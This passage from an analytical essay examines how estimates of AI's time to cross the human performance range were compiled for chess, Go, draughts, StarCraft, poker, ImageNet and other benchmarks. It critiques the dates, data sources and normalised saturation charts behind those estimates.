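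Neither version gives a traversal time, because the people in Shankar's study were all highly trained. Shankar and colleagues suggest testing people with less training in future work, to see whether they also do equally well on the original and new photographs. Such a test would supply the missing beginner level. AI Impacts' 81% is not a suitable substitute, because those people had five guesses per photograph and were scored against the old labels.

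## How studies of traversal times have used the databases

AI Impacts has estimated how long AI took to reach or cross the human range on six tasks: ImageNet, chess, Go, draughts, StarCraft and the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. For ImageNet, it used Papers with Code only to check progress after the crossing. For the other five, it took just one date from a regularly updated database, the Swedish Computer Chess Association's rating list. The other dates came from books, Wikipedia, research papers, a company announcement and private conversations.

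| Task | Beginner level reached | Top level reached | Published time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, from a graph in a book | 2006, from the Swedish list | About 49 years |
| Go | Before 1987, from experts' estimates | 2017, from a match | More than 30 years |
| Draughts | About 1956, from accounts of a demonstration | 1994, from a match | About 38 years |
| StarCraft | 1998, from conversations with programmers | 2018, from a match | About 21 years |
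| Diabetic retinopathy | None given | 2016, from a Google study | About 10 years, from just below expert level |

### Three board games

Katja Grace wrote the pages on all three board games. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), she puts the human range between Elo ratings of 800, for a beginner, and 2,882, the record Magnus Carlsen set in 2014.

The beginner date comes from Hans Moravec's 1999 book *Robot*, which graphs a machine at about 800 in 1957. Grace could not find where Moravec got the number. The machine was probably the Bernstein program, which the Chess Programming Wiki describes as the first complete chess program, so computers may have played at beginner level as soon as they could play whole games. A graph in a 2002 article by L. Stephen Coles, also without sources, shows a machine above 1,000 around 1950. Grace chose Moravec because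 he seemed more reliable and because she wanted to err towards a narrow human range. The later date shortens the traversal by seven years, which works against her earlier argument that AI crosses the range slowly.

The date for the top level is better documented. In 2006 the program Rybka 1.2 had a rating of 2,902 on the Swedish list, above Kasparov's 2,851, the highest human rating until then. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses the same list but dates the crossing to 2005, when Shredder 9 passed human levels. The one-year difference is small compared with a span of half a century. Both dates depend on the assumption that a rating on the Swedish list means the same as a rating in human tournaments.

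Grace did not end the traversal at Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov, which would have made it 40 years, because winning one match doesn't show that a machine is stronger overall. The EFF notebook couldn't have supplied the beginner date, because the Swedish list it copied starts in 1984, when the leading program already had a rating of 1,631.

For Go, Grace relied on her own 2013 report, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, which charts early playing strength. The estimates come from David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go, and from Sensei's Library, a wiki about the game. Fotland warned that the early data were poor because programs seldom entered human tournaments and so had no ratings. AI Impacts therefore gives only the latest possible date for when programs passed beginner level. The first Go program dates from 1968, so the traversal took between 30 and 49 years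 if the estimates are right.

The top date is 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in a three-game match. Grace supports this date with a calculation. A version of AlphaGo from October 2017 won 89 of 100 games against the version that had played Ke Jie in May, which is odds of about 8 to 1. If playing strength works as Elo ratings assume, multiplying those odds by the May version's odds against Ke Jie gives the October version's odds against him. The October version would therefore beat him more than half the time if the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against him, which is a safe assumption because the May version had just won the match.

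*A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, on computer-go.info, is a better record of Go programs, at least for some years. It plots public games between leading programs and people with known ratings, played on a full-size board with a known handicap. Its compiler warns that the hardware varied enormously, from two-core laptops at a 2014 event to 1,202 processors for AlphaGo in October 2015. AI Impacts doesn't cite this record. If it goes back far enough, its dated games against rated opponents would be stronger evidence of when programs passed beginner level than anyone's recollection.

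For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), Grace took most of her data from Wikipedia. She writes that she found several discrepancies there and considers the rest "somewhat unreliable". She dates the beginner crossing to about 1956, when Arthur Samuel of IBM demonstrated his program on television. IBM's share price reportedly rose fifteen points when shareholders saw the program, which she argues "weakly suggests" that it played at least as well as a beginner. In a footnote, she quotes better evidence from a 1997 book by Jonathan Schaeffer, the computer scientist whose team later solved the game, who wrote that Samuel's program could easily beat novices.

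Grace dates the beginner crossing to no later than the victory of Samuel's program over Robert Nealey, who became Connecticut champion four years later. The text dates the game to 1962, but the table lists "<1961" and gives a minimum traversal time of 33 years. With the 1962 date, the minimum is 32 years.

The date for top human level in draughts is 1994, when Schaeffer's program Chinook became world champion. Chinook had drawn six games with Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of cancer, and it never beat him. Grace therefore accepted six draws as top human level in draughts, but did not accept a match victory over the world champion as top human level in chess. The traversal times for the two games use different definitions of top human level.

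### StarCraft, eye disease and poker

Korzekwa (2020), who wrote AI Impacts' page on StarCraft, based the beginner date on discussions with people who write StarCraft programs for tournaments. He didn't use the game's built-in opponent because it has an information advantage. The discussions gave him the impression that a program could have beaten a new player without cheating from 1998 onwards. He calls this uncertain, and readers can't check it because the discussions were private.

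Korzekwa dates AI's arrival at the top of the human range to when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat MaNa, a professional who seems to have finished 13th in the 2018 championship series. He concludes only that AlphaStar played at a "broadly high professional level", but the table on the page labels the crossing "superhuman". The result also depends on whether the program is allowed to give commands faster than a human can.

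A more serious problem is that the two dates come from different games. The beginner date is for the original StarCraft and its expansion, Brood War, both released in 1998, while AlphaStar played the sequel, StarCraft II, released in 2010. If programs could already beat novices at StarCraft II when it came out, the traversal time would be about eight years instead of 21.

Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* has no beginner level and takes none of its results from an AI database. Doctors diagnose the disease from photographs of the back of the eye, and researchers score them on sensitivity (the share of sick patients they identify) and specificity (the share of healthy patients they clear). The paper averages the scores of 14 ophthalmologists from several studies and compares them with those of computer systems.

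| Test-taker | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 ophthalmologists | 82% | 95% |
| First algorithm, 1996 | 88.4% | 83.5% |
| Algorithm of 2007 | 86% | 77% |
| Algorithm of 2013 | 97% | 59% |
| Google, late 2016 | 97.5% | 93.4% |

The first algorithm found more sick patients than the average doctor but also raised more false alarms. Choosing a single crossing date therefore requires a rule for weighing missed patients against false alarms, as in pedestrian detection. Johnson requires a system to match experts on both, and writes that no system did so before Google's. By that rule, the Google result in the table also falls just short, because its specificity is 1.6 points below the doctors' average. The setting shown favours sensitivity, so a different setting of the same algorithm might pass both averages.

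Johnson also writes that progress from just below expert level took about ten years, but her dates, 1996 and 2016, are twenty years apart. The systems in between were tested on different sets of photographs, so their scores don't form a single series.

*AI Performance on Human Tasks* later used AI Impacts' table format for other tasks. Its poker entry covers Limit Hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, and gives 18 years from "above average" to superhuman play, based on two University of Alberta programs, Loki in 1997 and Cepheus in 2015. Another Alberta program, Polaris, narrowly lost to two professionals in 2007 and beat a team of professionals in 2008. Counting the 2008 win as top human level would give 11 years.

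The entry on summarising texts gives 14 years from beginner to average level, but the beginner date is for programs that pick out existing sentences and the average-level date is for programs that write new ones. For ImageNet, the writer set the beginner level at about twice the trained annotator's error and the superhuman level at half of it. Nobody tested people at either level. AI Impacts' median error for untrained people is almost four times the annotator's, and AI passed that median a year before it passed the writer's beginner level.

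### Many benchmarks on one axis

Charts that combine many benchmarks are far better known than AI Impacts' pages. Most derive from the opening figure of *Dynabench* (2021), a paper about language tests by Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues. They argued that AI used to take decades to pass human scores on benchmarks and now routinely takes a few years. Their figure sets each benchmark's first result at −1 and human performance at 0.

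The calculation is a form of normalisation, which means rescaling different scores to fit on one axis. If x₀ is the score at the benchmark's launch, h the human score and x a later score, then

s = (x − x₀) ÷ (h − x₀)

A system at the launch level has s = 0, and one at the human level has s = 1. Kiela and colleagues' figure plots s − 1. Contextual AI's *Plotting progress in AI*, a 2023 update by Kiela and others, gives the formula as (x − h) ÷ |x₀ − h|, which works only when higher scores are better. On a test that counts errors, it puts the launch level at +1 instead of −1, so error rates need converting to accuracy first. The formula for s works for both kinds of test.

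ImageNet is a good example because it has a score for untrained people. Here x₀ is 28.2%, the best error rate in the first contest in 2010, and h is 5.1%, the trained annotator's error rate.

| Result | Top-5 error | s | s − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best system of 2010 | 28.2% | 0 | −1 |
| Median untrained person | 19% | 0.40 | −0.60 |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 15.3% | 0.56 | −0.44 |
| Trained annotator | 5.1% | 1 | 0 |
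| Microsoft's network, December 2015 | 4.49% | 1.03 | 0.03 |

The chart would show a line rising from −1 in 2010 to 0 in 2015, so the time from launch to human parity is five years. The traversal time from untrained to trained human level is three years, because the AI took the first two years to reach the untrained level, at −0.60. The scale doesn't mark that level, so readers can't get the traversal time from the chart.

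Ghosh, in a blog post on evaluating AI, lists the time from a benchmark's release to human-level scores as about 14 years for MNIST, 3 for ImageNet, 2 for SQuAD and 1 for GPQA. The ImageNet figure should be five or six years, because the dataset came out in 2009 and its contest began in 2010. Three years is the usual estimate of how long AI took to go from untrained to trained human level on ImageNet, which is easy to confuse with the time since release.

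The launch score x₀ doesn't affect the date of parity, since s equals 1 exactly when x equals h. But the time from launch to parity does depend on when somebody decided to publish the test. Designers usually choose tests that current systems find hard, so the time to parity partly measures how much room for improvement they left. GLUE's designers thought that solving it was beyond existing methods, yet systems saturated it within a year. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examines whether features of the tests slow saturation. One of its hypotheses is that tests with questions written by people take longer to saturate than tests with synthetic ones.

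On some benchmarks, AI scores also start above the low human level, so a chart that begins at launch doesn't show when AI crossed it. On GPQA Diamond, for example, skilled non-experts scored 21.9%, while random guessing gets about 25%. Before the benchmark's launch, a program that could answer in the right format would have outscored them on average by guessing.

### How one dataset spread

Contextual AI took each benchmark's starting point from the best baseline result in the paper that introduced it. The company credits Papers with Code with making later results much easier to find, which is the clearest use of any of the four databases in these charts. Results missing from the site can also be missing from the charts, so a line can reach zero too late.

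Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024) has 12 of these series, from 1998 to 2023, and multiplies the scale by 100. TIME magazine published a version of the chart in 2023, with Contextual AI as its source. *Performance of AI models on various benchmarks from 1998 to 2024* (Bengio, 2024) is a chart from the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. Its series for MNIST, Switchboard, ImageNet, GLUE and both versions of SQuAD came from a single source, probably Contextual AI, whose data include all six. The report's team added newer benchmarks from the original papers.

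These charts share most of their data, so their appearance in several places does not show that several groups have measured the same acceleration. Meta AI's *Dynabench* announcement and *Dynatask* (2022), a paper on extending the platform, both repeat the claim that benchmarks are saturating ever faster, but they come from the same project.

Checking the copies is also hard. Our World in Data's chart data gives the title of the 2021 paper, but the citation links to the 2023 blog post. *Test scores of the AI relative to human performance* (2024), the site's metadata for the series, lists Contextual AI as the copyright holder and does not allow others to redistribute the data. *ImageNet* (Giattino, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023), a separate chart on the site, uses data from Papers with Code "with major processing". The site's two ImageNet lines therefore have different immediate sources, but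 many of their scores probably come from the same research papers.

The copies also changed what the lines seem to mean. Our World in Data replaced benchmark names with names of abilities, so HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, became "Code generation", and BIG-Bench Hard became "Complex reasoning". Readers can easily take a line above zero to mean that AI is better than people at the whole ability. *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* likewise objects to a 2024 headline in *Nature* because the evidence behind it was performance on particular benchmarks.

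Kiela and colleagues had made a similar point in the paper that began this line of research. They wrote that models with "super-human" scores, by the "narrow criteria" used to define human performance, still failed on simple examples. On their platform, people write questions meant to make a model fail, and other people check them. Across the first four tasks, 33% to 44% of the questions fooled the model. Models had passed the human score on SQuAD but were still far behind people on SQuAD-style questions written to be difficult for models.

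The 2023 series are out of date as well. Contextual AI found that BIG-Bench Hard was the only language benchmark on which models were still relatively far from the human score. Our World in Data doesn't expect to update the chart until January 2027, so its "Complex reasoning" line doesn't show the state of AI in 2026.

### Human levels on Epoch's scale

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, came closer to a real traversal time by adding people to Epoch AI's "Rosetta Stone" scale of model capability and benchmark difficulty. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* treats each group of people as another model, fitting its scores on several benchmarks together with the AI scores to estimate the group's capability. The Lab then fitted a straight line to the capabilities of the best three models at each date and read off when the line passed each group.

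| Group | Human scores used | Capability | AI crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 2 or 3 | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 4 | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | 3 | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2 | 2.97 | None given |
| Top performer | 2 | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

The time from average human to domain expert is 29 months, including 14 to reach skilled generalist. The expert date is plausible because models passed the two published expert scores on GPQA Diamond between September 2024 and April 2025. GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, had a capability of 2.81.

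The forecast that AI will match top performers in October 2027 extends a straight-line trend. The trend took 29 months to rise from the level of average people to that of domain experts, which it reached in May 2025. Top performers are 1.99 points above domain experts, the same distance that separates domain experts from average people, so the line needs another 29 months to reach them. The Lab gives a 95% interval of May 2027 to March 2028, and warns that it leaves out the uncertainty in the top performers' own level.

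That uncertainty is probably larger than the interval. The top level is based on the best GeoBench player and on one olympiad medallist's 90% on MATH, a score with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 99%. If the level depended on that medallist alone and the benchmark had a slope of 2, as in the earlier example of Epoch's formula, the score's uncertainty would move the crossing about 10 months earlier or 17 months later. The line may also have steepened. The Lab names FrontierMath among the hardest benchmarks, and the best score on its corrected Tiers 1 to 3 had reached 87% by mid-2026.

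The human scores for the lower groups have their own faults:

- The Lab lists the MATH scores of 40% and 90% under MATH Level 5, the hardest part of the test, but the two people had taken a sample from the whole test. They would probably have done worse on Level 5, so their capability is too high and AI's crossing date too late.
- The generalists' 21.9% on GPQA Diamond is below chance. Epoch removes the effect of guessing before it fits the scale, which would turn the score negative, and no capability number predicts a negative score.
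- The committee level uses the MIT teams' 35% on FrontierMath, from before Epoch corrected the answers.
- The Lab's text lists TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, among the benchmarks it removed, but the table of human scores in the main analysis still includes it.

The Lab's most important choice was to remove eight of the 38 benchmarks because their designers had made them easy for people and hard for AI. One was ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which a panel of ordinary people scored 98%. With all 38 included, average people appeared more capable than skilled generalists and domain experts.

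This odd result arises because the fit sets a benchmark's difficulty by how much AI systems struggle with it, so a puzzle that is trivial for people can count as very hard. Crowd workers took many such tests, so they got high capability numbers. Most of the generalists' scores came from difficult technical tests, on which they did badly. The formula for traversal time would then give a negative number, as it did on ImageNet when the "expert" was worse than the best beginner.

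The Lab tried to repair the full version by filling in missing scores. Wherever average people scored above 90%, it assumed that generalists and experts would score 100%. Most of the expert groups then moved back above average people, but average people still came out higher than they should. The Lab concluded that it needs scores for average people on hard tests and for experts on easy ones.

Removing the eight benchmarks is defensible for a study of technical skill, and the Lab published both versions. But the Lab chose the set that produced what it calls the "expected hierarchy", so the order of the groups is not independent evidence that the scale works. The 29-month figure covers only technical and scientific tests, which excludes the tasks on which ordinary people stayed ahead longest.

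The Lab lists most of these limits itself. Most groups have only two to four scores, from studies with different time limits, tools and rewards, and one number can't represent all of a person's abilities. The Lab also warns that reaching expert level on a benchmark doesn't mean a model can replace an expert at work.

A commenter on the study objected to the names of the groups, arguing that if AI had passed the average human in 2022, average people would no longer be employable, but they still are. The commenter thought the study showed that AI can do increasingly complex tasks, which METR's time horizons had already made obvious. The Lab replied that its baselines come from real experts who took the tests under time limits and did worse than leading models.

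The reply answers part of the objection, since a crossing on a test can be real even if nobody loses a job over it. But two of the scores don't fit the Lab's description. The expert score on MMLU is an estimate by the benchmark's designers, according to the Lab's own table, and the committee score on PRBench Finance measures how often experts agreed with each other. The commenter's complaint about names is also still valid, because "average human" in the study means crowd workers on two or three tests.

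### Who copied from whom

The table traces each compilation to the places where its makers found their data. The last column lists what they measured or collected themselves.

| Compilation | Data taken from | New data |
|---|---|---|
| EFF notebook (Eckersley and Nasser) | Eight earlier collections, including Grace's 2013 report and the Swedish chess list | Results entered by hand from papers |
| Papers with Code | EFF notebook, NLP-progress and official leaderboards | Results from volunteers and software |
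| AI Impacts, chess | Moravec's graph, the Swedish list and Wikipedia | None |
| AI Impacts, Go | Grace's 2013 report and Wikipedia | None |
| AI Impacts, draughts | Wikipedia and Schaeffer's book | None |
| AI Impacts, StarCraft | DeepMind's announcement | Conversations with programmers |
| AI Impacts, diabetic retinopathy | Medical papers | Average of 14 doctors' published scores |
| AI Impacts, ImageNet | Contest results and Microsoft's paper | Five untrained people's scores |
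| *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, poker | Accounts of each program | None |
| Contextual AI | The 2021 chart, benchmark papers and Papers with Code | Starting points and scaling |
| Our World in Data, 12 benchmarks | Contextual AI | Names of abilities |
| Our World in Data, ImageNet | Papers with Code | Processing only |
| *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* | Epoch AI's scale and published human scores | Human levels on the scale |

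The EFF's other sources included a collection by Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, Sarah Constantin's *Performance Trends in AI*, and surveys of visual question answering and reading comprehension. Grace's 2013 report was a source for the EFF notebook and also supplied AI Impacts' Go estimate, so any agreement between the two about early Go programs would not be independent confirmation.

Only seven largely separate sets of records contain any evidence on how long AI takes to go from a low to a high human level. They cover chess, Go, draughts, StarCraft, poker, ImageNet and the technical benchmarks on Epoch's scale. The diabetic retinopathy page and the normalised charts have no low level, and the charts come largely from one dataset. The summarisation estimate combines two different tasks.

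Of the seven, only the Policy Lab's study took its AI scores from one of the four databases. None of the other six took a crossing date directly from the EFF notebook, Papers with Code or the AI Index. The compilers were also not fully independent of each other, since Grace wrote three of the pages and Korzekwa wrote two and advised the writer of the poker estimate.

### Are rough dates good enough?

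The compilers acknowledge that their dates are rough. Grace describes the early Go figures as "informed guesses", and the Policy Lab says its projected dates are for building intuition. The argument for publishing such estimates is that an error of a few years makes little difference to a traversal that took decades. Requiring complete records would also leave nothing to report about chess before 1984.

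One way to test this defence is to replace each date with another that the same sources would support.

| Task | Published time | Shortest alternative | Longest alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 49 years | 40 years, ending with Deep Blue | 56 years, starting with Coles's graph |
| Go | More than 30 years | 30 years | 49 years, starting with the first program |
| Draughts | 38 years | 32 years, starting with the 1962 game | 43 years, starting with the first program |
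| StarCraft | 21 years | 8 years, using only StarCraft II | 21 years |
| Poker | 18 years | 11 years, ending with Polaris | 32 years, starting with a program of 1983 |
| ImageNet | 3 years | 6 months | 50 months |

The defence holds for the board games, since every alternative still gives a traversal time of three decades or more. For chess, even without any data from before the Swedish list began in 1984, the traversal time would be at least 21 years, because programs were already well past beginner level that year and reached the top of the human range in 2005. Of the three games, Go has the weakest evidence, because its minimum depends on the recollections of people who watched early programs play.

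The defence is weaker for StarCraft and poker, where the estimates can change by a factor of two or three, and for ImageNet, where the estimate can change by a factor of eight. An error of a year or two is small compared with the chess traversal but can be as long as the whole traversal on a modern benchmark.

Even so, the longest ImageNet estimate is far shorter than the shortest one for any board game, which is too large a gap for errors in dates to explain. The human ranges can explain it, because the chess range runs from a beginner to the best player in history, while the ImageNet range runs from someone with no practice to someone with about eight hours of it. Eight hours of practice would not take a chess beginner far above a rating of 800, so the equivalent range in chess is only a small part of the one programs took 49 years to cross. Nobody knows how long they took to cross that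 part, because the records from the 1950s and 1960s are too poor.
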